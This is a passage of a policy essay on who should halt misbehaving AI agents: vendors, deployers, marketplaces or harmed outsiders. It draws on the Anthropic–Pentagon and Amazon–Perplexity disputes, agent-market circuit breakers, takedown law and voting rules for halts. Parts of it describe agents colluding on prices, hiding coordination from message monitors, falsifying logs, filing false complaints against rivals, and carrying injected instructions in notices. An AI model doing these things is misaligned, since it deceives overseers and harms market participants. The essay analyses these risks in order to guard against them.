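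Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to an offer Anthropic made in the negotiations, which he said would have required the Pentagon to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions.

Anthropic answered that once it supplies Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts either. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interrupt the model. The company could therefore enforce its two restrictions only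 through the contract.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and in court it backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.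 United States Department of War*.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of a remote switch. But a model can also stop mid-task because its training leads it to refuse, without the vendor doing anything at that moment. Katsas's words seem to fit this risk better. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, though no test will cover every situation in a war.

Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. A hospital could have the same concern about an agent that orders blood for transfusions, since it would want to know exactly when vendor A might stop the agent and whether anyone would call the hospital first.

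Whether a provider can halt an agent depends on where the model runs. A provider that hosts the model can cut off a customer within minutes, but if the model runs on the customer's servers, requiring the provider to act first would achieve nothing, and the customer needs its own way to stop the agent. Lawmakers who want every large provider to have an off switch would also have to decide whether it should work on models used in weapons systems or hospitals.

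Providers can answer part of the objection by acting only on evidence they can judge themselves. Vendor A is well placed to recognise 200 accounts testing stolen cards, and it can close them without affecting anyone else's. It should leave the question of how many gloves are too many to someone with the knowledge to answer it.

### The deployer knows what stopping costs

The dispute also showed how quickly different customers could stop using the same vendor's models. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, although it had just declared Anthropic a security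 risk.

A vendor that saw only these customers' traffic could hardly have known which of them needed six months. The dates are only a rough guide to how disruptive stopping would be, because the agencies were obeying a president and the Pentagon had other reasons to keep Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before the order. Still, the Pentagon could plan a gradual withdrawal because it knew where it used the model.

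Deployers don't always have this knowledge ready. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude. A deployer that expects to act first should list what depends on an agent when it starts using the agent.

On the marketplace, the hospital group can choose a safe moment to stop its buying agent. It can let the agent finish an order for gloves that surgeons need tomorrow, cancel the next 300 cases and have staff order by telephone until the agent is running again. Vendor A could stop the agent just as fast, but it would not know when it was safe to do so.

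The main objection is that a deployer may profit from an agent that harms others. Suppose the distributor earns an extra $2,000 an hour while its selling agent raises prices during the shortage, and the shortage costs hospitals and clinics $5,000 an hour. Stopping the agent would save $3,000 an hour overall. But if the distributor expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, continuing earns it $2,000 an hour and costs it $1,000. It will stop voluntarily only if it expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm ($2,000 divided by $5,000).

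Competition makes this worse. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that if safety checks make an agent slower or more expensive, careless agents will win business from careful ones. For example, a distributor that pauses its selling agent whenever prices look odd would lose orders to competitors that keep theirs running.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring agents to deposit a bond before they accept high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer confirmed that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to an insurance pool or to the party it harmed. A large enough bond would push the distributor's expected payment above 40%. The bond would strengthen the incentive to stop, but it wouldn't show a deployer what other companies' agents are doing. In the glove loop, each agent stayed within its limits, so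 perhaps nobody would lose a bond.

Deployers also fail to act for reasons other than bad incentives. OpenAI had little to gain from letting its agents roam in June, but its staff judged that they didn't need to stop the run.

### The platform can see what agents do together

Price collusion can be invisible to each firm involved. Suppose three distributors' selling agents each charge $50 a case. Each agent learns that when it cuts its price, the other two follow within minutes and nobody gains customers. The agents stop cutting prices, and over a month all three drift up to $60. Each distributor's records show that its agent matched competitors' prices. The marketplace's operator sees all three prices rise together while delivery times and the number of orders stay the same.

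Agents can collude without exchanging any messages, as with the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching a market's transactions for signs of collusion, such as goods sold in a circle or matching prices among supposedly independent agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that do communicate might hide their coordination in text that looks innocent, so monitoring messages could miss it.

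A marketplace can detect the pattern but can't prove the cause from prices alone. All three distributors may buy from the same factory, which may have raised its price. Suspending all three agents would leave the hospitals without gloves, so a sensible first response would be to ask the distributors for their costs and slow automatic price changes.

*Distributional AGI Safety* also contains a fuller plan for halting agents in a market. The plan is based on the idea that very general abilities may first appear in groups of specialised agents that trade skills, before any single system has them. Testing each agent separately would miss these abilities. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade inside a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world.

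Their circuit breakers would start automatically when some measure of risk crossed a threshold. The measures include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of some resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would depend on how far the trouble had spread:

| Level | Response in the proposal | Version for gloves |
|---|---|---|
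| One agent or group | Raise its transaction costs or limit its requests | The buying agent pays a higher fee or may order once a day |
| One part of the market | Apply the same limits to everyone in it | All automated glove trading slows down |
| The whole market | Pause all non-essential activity | Only urgent medical orders go through |

A full halt would also need a way to stop work that agents had delegated. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market track every task an agent delegates inside it. They would also tie the identity of every agent, including those that other agents create, to a verified legal owner. Authorised overseers could then stop one action, one agent or a chain of agents, and some automated systems might receive the same power because people would be too slow.

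These proposals are designs for a future economy of agents and come without an experiment showing how well they would work. Some would have failed in the glove loop. The three agents made only a few large orders and bookings, so the number of transactions would hardly have changed, and a small fee on each order would not have discouraged the hospital group from buying 300 cases. A trigger based on one buyer's share of the available gloves would have worked better, so a marketplace has to choose measures that suit the goods it sells.

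The plan also assumes that the market can control its connections to everything else. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because the market's value comes from letting agents affect the outside world, and every connection that allows this can also let harm spread.

### Amazon's bans on other companies' shopping agents

A platform that decides which agents may enter can also use that power against competitors. Courts have begun to consider this risk in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts.

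Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Amazon saw a danger to its store and called the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. The question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's own computer fetches the pages from Amazon.

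The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity because the user accesses Amazon and the Assistant is only a tool. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The court also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

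The ruling does not force Amazon to admit agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a legal regime for agentic AI. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon relied on those terms against another company. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time under contract law. Amazon alleges that information from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something Perplexity told the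 appeals court. The ruling depends on a particular account of how the Assistant works, so new evidence about that could change the outcome.

For now, a shop in Amazon's position can use technical measures to block an agent and can enforce its contract with the customer. It will have more trouble getting a court order under hacking law against the maker of an agent that runs in the customer's browser. The glove marketplace is in a stronger position because the hospital group has signed the marketplace's membership terms and deploys the buying agent itself.

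Amazon gave several reasons for blocking Muse, not all of them about safety. It said Muse doesn't identify itself, which would make it hard for Amazon to find the company responsible for a faulty agent. It also said Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. If it does, a break-in at Meta could expose Amazon's customers. Meta says Muse can't see passwords and that anything users share goes into secure storage. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. That may inconvenience customers, but it gives Amazon a commercial reason for the block too.

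In a comment on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman accepts that site operators need legal power to fend off hostile attacks but expects them to claim more than they need. The glove marketplace might not only tolerate a harmful agent that brings in fees but also suspend a harmless one that competes with its own buying agent.

Published rules would limit this temptation if they specified how agents must behave. Meta could comply with a rule that every agent must identify itself and must not store passwords, but a published ban on all outside agents would leave customers with only the marketplace's own service. The marketplace should therefore have to link each ban to a specific risk.

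Equal treatment is easier to check than motive. If the marketplace runs its own buying agent, that agent should face the same order limits as its members' agents. An outside auditor could then compare how often the marketplace suspends its own agent and its members' agents for the same conduct. The auditor would also need records of near misses, since a marketplace could treat rivals more strictly by watching them more closely.

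An appeal should go to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the marketplace. An emergency suspension can come before the appeal, because waiting for a hearing would give a harmful agent time to continue. But a marketplace should hear the other side before it permanently bans a whole class of agents. It has time to do so in a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity, which had been in court for months.

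### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers have long asked a similar question about accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and then to act on the comparison. Being well placed to act matters here because a company may know that a halt is worthwhile and still prefer not to make one.

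| | Model provider | Deployer | Platform operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Misuse across customers and faults in the model | The task and the cost of stopping it | Orders and prices across all members |
| Speed | Fast if its monitoring covers the problem and it hosts the model | Fast if someone is watching | Fast for patterns it measures |
| Precision | A customer's account or a whole model | One agent, at a chosen moment | One agent, one product or the whole market |
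| Incentive | Protects its reputation but loses paying use | May profit from continuing | Earns fees from trade and may compete with the agent |
| Collateral disruption | From one customer's other agents to every customer | Usually its own work | From one member to everyone trading |

The total cost of a problem is roughly *ht* + *d*, where *h* is the harm in dollars per hour, *t* is the number of hours a company takes to stop it, and *d* is the disruption in dollars caused by the halt. The figures below are invented for the glove loop, with harm set at $1,000 an hour. Vendor A learns of the problem only when the clinic complains, the hospital group finds it at the next stock check, and the marketplace notices the pattern in its orders.

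| Who acts | Hours until the halt | Disruption from the halt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A suspends the hospital group's account | 48 | $20,000 | $68,000 |
| The hospital group stops its buying agent | 30 | $500 | $30,500 |
| The marketplace pauses glove trading | 2 | $6,000 | $8,000 |

Having the marketplace act first costs the least here because it notices the problem 28 hours before the hospital group does. Its pause causes $5,500 more in disruption, so it is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about $200 an hour. Below that rate, the marketplace should warn the hospital group and let it stop its own agent.

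Preparation can also change the ranking. If the hospital group connected an alarm to its stock limit and stopped the agent within an hour, the total would fall to $1,500. The alarm would be worth buying even at a few thousand dollars. A rule that the marketplace always acts first might discourage the hospital group from installing one.

Mistaken pauses matter as much as speed. If the marketplace paused trading over harmless activity four times for every real loop it caught, the false alarms would add $24,000 and bring its total cost to $32,000. The hospital group would then be slightly cheaper, even without the alarm. The marketplace could reduce the cost of its mistakes by slowing orders before it pauses them.

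### How the answer changes with the harm

The same marketplace would need different first movers for different problems:

| What goes wrong | Who should act first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The buying agent orders 3,000 cases because it misread 300 | The hospital group | It knows what it needs and can cancel one order |
| Three companies' agents keep reacting to one another | The marketplace | It sees all the orders and can pause one product |
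| Selling agents hold prices up together | The marketplace, with an outside check | It sees all the prices but may gain from high ones |
| A thief uses 200 accounts on one provider's model | Vendor A | Only vendor A can connect the accounts |
| A new version of the model repeats orders | Vendor A, if it hosts the model | It can restore the old version for everyone |
| The logistics agent reserves trucks it will not use | The freight firm | No provider runs its open-weight model |
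| An agent that orders blood behaves strangely | The hospital group | A badly timed halt could injure a patient |

Collusion is the hardest of these cases because the company that can see it has a reason to ignore it. Suppose the marketplace takes 3% of each sale and hospitals buy 10,000 cases of gloves a week, even when the price rises from $50 to $60 a case. The marketplace's weekly income from gloves then rises from $15,000 to $18,000. The marketplace passes the first half of Calabresi and Hirschoff's test but may fail the second, so a competition authority or independent monitor should receive the price data too.

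The blood-ordering agent needs an exception to the marketplace's usual powers. If the agent suddenly doubles its orders, the marketplace could hold the extra units and let the normal amount through while it calls the hospital. The hospital would have to keep someone available at all hours to answer and take over the ordering, because otherwise it could not fairly demand that others leave the agent alone.

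In the first few minutes, companies often won't know which kind of problem they have. An order for 3,000 cases could result from a misread number, a stolen login or the start of an epidemic. The marketplace can hold the order for an hour while it checks with the hospital group. A delay that short does little harm if the hospitals have a few days' supply. If the hospital group recognises a mistake, it can correct its own agent. If it says it never sent the order, the marketplace should revoke the login and warn vendor A, which can check whether the same thing is happening to its other customers.

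## What should people harmed by someone else's agent be able to do?

In the glove shortage, the hospital group, the marketplace and vendor A can each stop something, but the clinic, which has no contract with any of them, cannot. It may not even know agents are involved. A person or company in this position has five options, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What exists now | Whom the victim must identify first | How long it takes |
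|---|---|---|---|
| Block the agent at one's own boundary | Anyone can filter traffic to their own systems | Nobody, but the victim must recognise the agent's traffic | Minutes, once someone notices |
| Send a notice that someone must answer | Rules for illegal content, copyright and intimate images, but none for agents' conduct | The service that hosts the material, and where the material is | 48 hours for intimate images in the US; often no fixed deadline |
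| Demand a temporary pause | No general right; a platform may offer one in its terms | The platform or the deployer | Minutes if they agree |
| Ask a regulator | In the EU, a complaint about a breach of the AI Act | The system or company responsible | No deadline for a decision |
| Ask a court | An injunction, sometimes against people nobody can name | Someone the court can order to act | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling |

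Blocking is the only option that doesn't require anyone else's cooperation, and Hugging Face used it to defend itself in July. But it protects only the party that does the blocking. It doesn't help the clinic, which has nothing to block because its problem is that its gloves aren't arriving.

A company whose technical blocks fail may turn to the courts, but American courts have not always helped. Perez describes how eBay won an order in 2000 against a program that kept collecting its listings despite technical barriers. Three years later, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel because the emails it objected to had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. LinkedIn spent more than five years in a dispute with hiQ, a company that copied its members' profiles, and prevailed through its contract terms and a settlement. A victim who has no contract with an agent's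 deployer can't rely on such terms.

Regulators can act without a contract, but they owe the victim little. Under the EU AI Act, a person who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint "into account". Harm alone is not grounds for a complaint, and the glove orders probably broke none of the Act's rules. Perez proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should have to give a reasoned decision within a set period. Affected third parties should have the same right, since they may notice the harm before any deployer does.

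A court can sometimes help a victim who doesn't know who is responsible. In 2011 an English court granted an injunction barring unidentified people from distributing intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. An order like this still has to reach someone who can obey it. The claimant also needs money, evidence and time, and a small clinic that is running out of gloves may have none of these.

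### A right to stop and a right to be heard

Some older machines let an outsider who sees danger stop them, while others only let that person alert someone who decides whether to stop them.

| Machine | Who may raise the alarm | Who decides whether to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | The same person, by pressing the button |
| London Underground train, at least partly at a platform | Any passenger | The same passenger, because the alarm applies the brakes |
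| London Underground train between stations | Any passenger | Nobody on the spot; the train continues to the next station |
| California oil refinery | Any employee | The qualified operator in charge of the unit |

A right to stop an agent is of little use if nobody knows about it. Escalators, for example, are usually safe to stop, but riders have to know about the stop button. After the death near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority reminded riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked.

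Trains are harder to stop safely, because a train halted in a tunnel is difficult to leave and blocks the trains behind it. Refineries are harder still because, like chemical plants, they need an orderly shutdown. Under a rule California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, but someone who knows how to shut the unit down makes the decision. Federal law gives these employees only a right to refuse work that seems likely to cause death or serious injury.

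The clinic's position is like the refinery employee's, though the clinic is a neighbour rather than staff. It knows that something is wrong, but it can't tell which agent to stop or what else would stop with it. A right to be heard would therefore suit it better than a stop button, but that right helps only if the listener takes the warning seriously. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed control-room alarms to a familiar, harmless problem, and four workers died.

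### Two unanswered alarms on the London Underground

On August 25, 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train at Holland Park station. A passenger pulled the alarm just as the train was leaving, and the brakes stopped it with part of the first carriage in the tunnel. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reconstructs the next four minutes.

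Passengers pulled seven alarms. The driver used the intercom to ask one carriage what was wrong, and people shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. He called the control centre and left his cab to investigate, without making an announcement to the whole train. The doors stayed locked because the rules required him to investigate before opening them while part of the train was in a tunnel. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, people began climbing out between the carriages. About 13 people, including at least two children, got out before the driver opened the doors.

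The alarm stopped the train within seconds, but the response failed. Nobody had told the driver that staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell to the control centre. Smoke alone doesn't explain the panic, since passengers at another station reportedly stayed calm in heavier smoke three months later.

Almost the same thing happened at Clapham Common on May 5, 2023, on a train carrying about 500 people. Around 100 of them got out by themselves, some through windows that people had smashed. According to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), passengers heard nothing about what was happening for around four and a half minutes. The alarms on these trains have a "Driver Aware" sign that lights up, which can confirm that an alarm has registered but not whether help is coming.

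A member of staff on the platform could have opened the doors from outside, but radioed the station manager for permission about ten seconds before the first passengers climbed out, then reported twice more that people were breaking windows. The manager tried once to call back and could not get through. The control centre gave permission more than two minutes after the request. At Holland Park, by contrast, a manager who had gone to the platform on his own initiative opened a set of doors.

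An outsider who reports an agent will often be right that something is wrong but mistaken about the cause. The same was true of the passengers, since neither train was on fire. Staff at Clapham Common received reports of smoke every week, and the cause was often hot dust on the brakes.

London Underground had a chance to learn from the first incident. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* records that the company reviewed the design of the alarm equipment after 2013 and proposed no further action. The company used Holland Park as an example in staff training for some years but later dropped it from the syllabus, Railway Gazette reported. Almost a year after investigators made three recommendations about Clapham Common, two were still open, according to Stewart (2025), writing for the rail regulator. A marketplace that sets up a hotline for reports about agents would have to rehearse using it,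 or its staff may be as unprepared as London Underground's when several reports arrive at once.

### How notices work for online content

Websites already receive huge numbers of complaints from strangers, and are legally required to handle some of these complaints in a set way. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosting services to accept electronic notices about illegal content. The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and declares that the notice is made in good faith. The service must confirm receipt, decide without undue delay and tell the sender what it decided. If it removes the content, it must also give its reasons to the user who posted it.

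The act gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has approved for their expertise and accuracy. They can lose this status if their notices are often wrong. Platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends plainly unfounded ones.

American copyright law relies more on the two sides to police each other. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from paying damages for it. The user who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the site must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who sent the first notice goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in either notice can be liable for the harm it causes.

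Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a platform that receives a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent must do so within 48 hours and try to find identical copies. The request does not require a court order.

None of these time limits would suit agents. At the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face on July 11, an agent could take more than 15,000 actions in 48 hours. The copyright rules are also slow to correct mistakes. Under similar rules, a false notice might halt a hospital group's buying agent for two weeks.

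The requirement to give an exact location also fits agents poorly, because an agent may use several accounts and services in an hour, whereas a photograph stays at one web address. The clinic doesn't know that it is dealing with an agent, so it couldn't complete a form that required it to name one.

### Rivals, pranksters and false notices

The case against letting outsiders stop agents is that some would do it for fun or profit. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them, and a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of almost 19 minutes each.

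A prankster can stop only the train they are on, but a single program could send thousands of notices online under invented names. A company's own agent might also learn that complaints about competitors increase its sales. If every notice automatically paused an agent for two hours, a distributor could keep its rival's selling agent out of the market for a week at almost no cost.

Copyright notices show that this fear is realistic. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two people of using at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web pages. Google said they were trying to remove competing T-shirt sellers from its search results.

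Honest mistakes are a larger problem than fraud in most of the evidence. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's search engine. About one in 25 requests targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter were of questionable validity. Bulk senders dominate this system, so the figures are only a rough guide to what individual victims of agents would send.

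Penalties for false notices have done little to solve the problem. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a mother's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. She sued over the notice, and an appeals court held that a sender who honestly believes a notice is justified is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. The two sides settled after more than ten years. A sender who uses a false name or lives abroad may never face a penalty.

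These are good reasons to deny outsiders a general power to stop agents, but they don't justify ignoring their reports. In two cases, an outsider should also be able to do more than complain.

One case is when an agent controls a physical machine. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. He would require such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use. Misuse would be no worse than with an escalator's stop button, since the person has to be in the room.

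The other case is when an agent acts directly on the person who complains. If the logistics agent floods a truck owner with booking requests, the truck owner should be able to make the agent's host or the marketplace block those requests at once, without proving that they are harmful. A prankster would gain little from this power because the agent could still work with everyone else.

### What a notice about an agent should contain

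For wider harm, such as a glove shortage, the victim needs someone to investigate. A useful notice would describe the effects and leave the diagnosis to the recipient:

| Part of the notice | What the clinic might write |
|---|---|
| Who is sending it, and how to reach them now | The clinic's manager, with a phone number that staff answer day and night |
| What happened and when | The wholesaler has refused three orders for gloves since Monday |
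| Any trace of an agent, if the sender has one | None, but the wholesaler says marketplace members are buying everything |
| When the harm becomes serious | Gloves will run out on Thursday, and the clinic will have to cancel minor surgery |
| The mildest measure that would help | Hold large automated orders for two hours and check whether hospitals need the gloves |
| A declaration | The facts are true as far as the manager knows |

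If an agent attacked a company's servers, the company could add internet addresses, account names and copies of its logs to its notice. These details help the recipient find the right agent and avoid stopping others. Recipients that use a language model to sort notices should expect some senders to hide instructions to the model in the text.

The clinic should send its notice to the marketplace, which can see all the orders. Outside a marketplace, it is harder to know whom to notify. Many websites publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and public registries list a contact for abuse from a given internet address. These contacts usually reach the owner of a site or network, who may not know which customer's agent is responsible. In an open environment, there is also no central authority to forward the notice.

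Copyright law offers a practical solution. American websites must register a contact in a public directory to qualify for its protection from damages. Lawmakers could create a similar directory for agents and give marketplaces, cloud hosts and model providers some legal protection only if they register. A company that received a notice it could not act on would have to pass it to one that could, and tell the sender where it had gone. The victim would then need to find only one of the companies involved. The companies would be responsible for identifying the deployer, and could do so without revealing the deployer's name to the victim.

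The contact must be able to act or to wake someone who can, unlike the inbox that received OpenAI's warning to Services Australia. A person should reply to urgent notices within about 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI has set its own staff for investigating serious alerts. The reply should explain what the company has found, what it is doing and when the sender will hear more. The passengers at Holland Park and Clapham Common lacked roughly this information.

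### What happens if nobody answers

On Victorian railways, train crews put small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next train of an obstruction. A driver who heard one go off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

A similar rule for agents would need a milder response than a full stop, since anyone can send a notice. It should also depend on what the agent does:

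| What the notice reports | What happens after 30 minutes without an answer |
|---|---|
| An agent is placing unusually large orders | The marketplace holds the agent's new large orders for two hours |
| An agent is attacking the sender's systems | The host continues to block its traffic to the sender and cuts its other outgoing connections until someone has checked it |
| An agent that orders blood is behaving strangely | Normal orders go through, extra units wait, and the marketplace phones the hospital |
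| Something looks odd, but nobody is suffering harm | Nothing automatic; a person reviews the notice within a day |

A mild default can be worthwhile even if most notices are wrong. Suppose, as before, that the glove loop does $1,000 of harm an hour, and that a two-hour hold on large orders costs the hospital group $100. If the notice is right, the hold prevents $2,000 of harm, so holds save more than they cost as long as more than one notice in twenty is right. Pausing all glove trading for two hours, at a cost of $6,000, would cost more than it saved even if every notice were right.

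Once people learn that an unanswered notice has an automatic effect, rivals would send more false ones, perhaps at night when they expected nobody to reply, and the share of correct notices could fall below one in twenty. The marketplace can limit this by answering quickly, because the automatic effect applies only to unanswered notices. It can also consider the sender's record, as European platforms do. An association of clinics whose earlier notices had proved accurate could get an immediate hold, while a sender with a history of false notices would get no automatic hold. A clinic sending its first notice would still get a phone call.

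## Should one party be enough to trigger a halt, and who may restart the agents?

Suppose the marketplace, the hospital group, vendor A and an independent monitor can each call for a pause in glove trading. If one call is enough, they will rarely miss an emergency, but they will also stop trade over many false alarms. If all four have to call, false alarms will rarely stop trade, but a single party that doesn't respond or isn't convinced can prevent a necessary pause.

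### One call, several calls or all of them

Let *n* be the number of parties, *m* the probability that a party misses a real emergency, and *f* the probability that it raises a false alarm on a normal day. For now, assume that the parties make mistakes independently.

Suppose each of *n* parties independently misses an emergency with probability *m* and raises a false alarm with probability *f*. If one party can halt trade, the group misses an emergency only when every party misses it, which has probability *m*ⁿ. The group halts trade by mistake when any party raises a false alarm, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If all parties must agree, the group misses an emergency with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ and halts trade by mistake with probability *f*ⁿ.

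A rule that requires *k* of *n* parties to call for a halt lies between these extremes. It fails to trigger a halt in an emergency when fewer than *k* parties notice. The probability of this failure is the sum of C(*n*, *i*)(1 − *m*)ⁱ*m*ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parties from *n*.

Suppose each of the four parties misses 30% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal days.

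| Calls needed | Emergencies missed | Normal days with a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 35% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 76% | Almost none |

A single party deciding alone would miss 30% of emergencies and wrongly halt trade on 5% of normal days. Requiring two of the four parties to call for a halt would reduce both kinds of error.

False halts can outnumber real ones because emergencies are rare. If an emergency occurs on one day in a hundred, there will be about ten in 1,000 days. If one call is enough, the group halts trade in nearly all ten emergencies but also on about 184 normal days, so 19 out of 20 halts are mistakes. Staff who see that many false halts may stop taking halts seriously. If two calls are needed, the group catches nine emergencies and makes 14 false halts.

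The best rule depends on how much a false halt costs. Suppose an emergency occurs on 1% of days and missing one costs $1 million. The average daily cost is then 0.01 × the miss rate × $1 million, plus 0.99 × the false-halt rate × the cost of a false halt.

| Calls needed | Daily cost if a false halt costs $10,000 | Daily cost if a false halt costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | $1,917 | $265 |
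| 2 of 4 | $976 | $851 |
| 3 of 4 | $3,488 | $3,483 |
| 4 of 4 | $7,599 | $7,599 |

The best number of calls to require for a halt depends on the ratio between the harm from a false halt and the harm from a missed emergency, not on their absolute sizes. Requiring one call is best when a false halt does less than about 0.45% as much harm as a missed emergency. Above that, two calls are best, until three become best at about 20%. Unanimity is best only if a false halt does nearly nine times as much harm as the emergency, and a halt that disruptive would not be worth making even in a real emergency.

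The glove loop does $1,000 of harm an hour, or $48,000 if it runs for two days. With that much at stake, one call should be enough for any measure that costs less than about $210, such as the two-hour hold on large orders, which costs $100. The $6,000 pause in all glove trading should need two calls. Many parties can therefore be allowed to trigger halts that are cheap, brief and narrow, while broad halts need agreement.

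### When the parties make the same mistakes

Having four parties adds less protection if they share data or tools. Suppose the marketplace, vendor A and the monitor all use the same language model to read the trading records, so they always agree. Under the two-call rule, their shared opinion decides every case. The group misses 30% of emergencies and makes false halts on 5% of normal days, the same rates as one party deciding alone. Tomašev and colleagues likewise describe their layers of protection for agent markets as robust if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

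Chemical plants have long used this kind of voting. Engineers often fit three sensors to measure the same pressure or temperature, and the plant shuts down when two of the three show danger. One broken sensor therefore cannot cause or prevent a shutdown by itself. But if all three sit on the same clogged pipe, they fail together, so engineers may use different types of sensor or place them apart.

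Voting among sensors also gives little protection if an attacker controls the equipment that counts the votes. Perez describes Triton, malware built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

An agent that falsifies its logs could also mislead everyone who relies on them, so at least one party should have evidence that no agent can edit, such as a count of the boxes in the hospital group's warehouse.

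The parties may also wait for one another to act, as riders did when they walked past the man caught in the escalator near Boston. If each of four parties misses 75% of emergencies because it expects someone else to act, together they miss 32%, slightly more than one attentive party would miss alone.

Dishonest parties are a further problem, because their errors are not random. If one call is enough, a distributor with that power could halt its rivals every day. If all must agree, it could block every halt that would cost it money. Two calls out of four limit both abuses:

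| One dishonest party out of four, with two calls needed | Emergencies missed | Normal days with a false halt |
|---|---|---|
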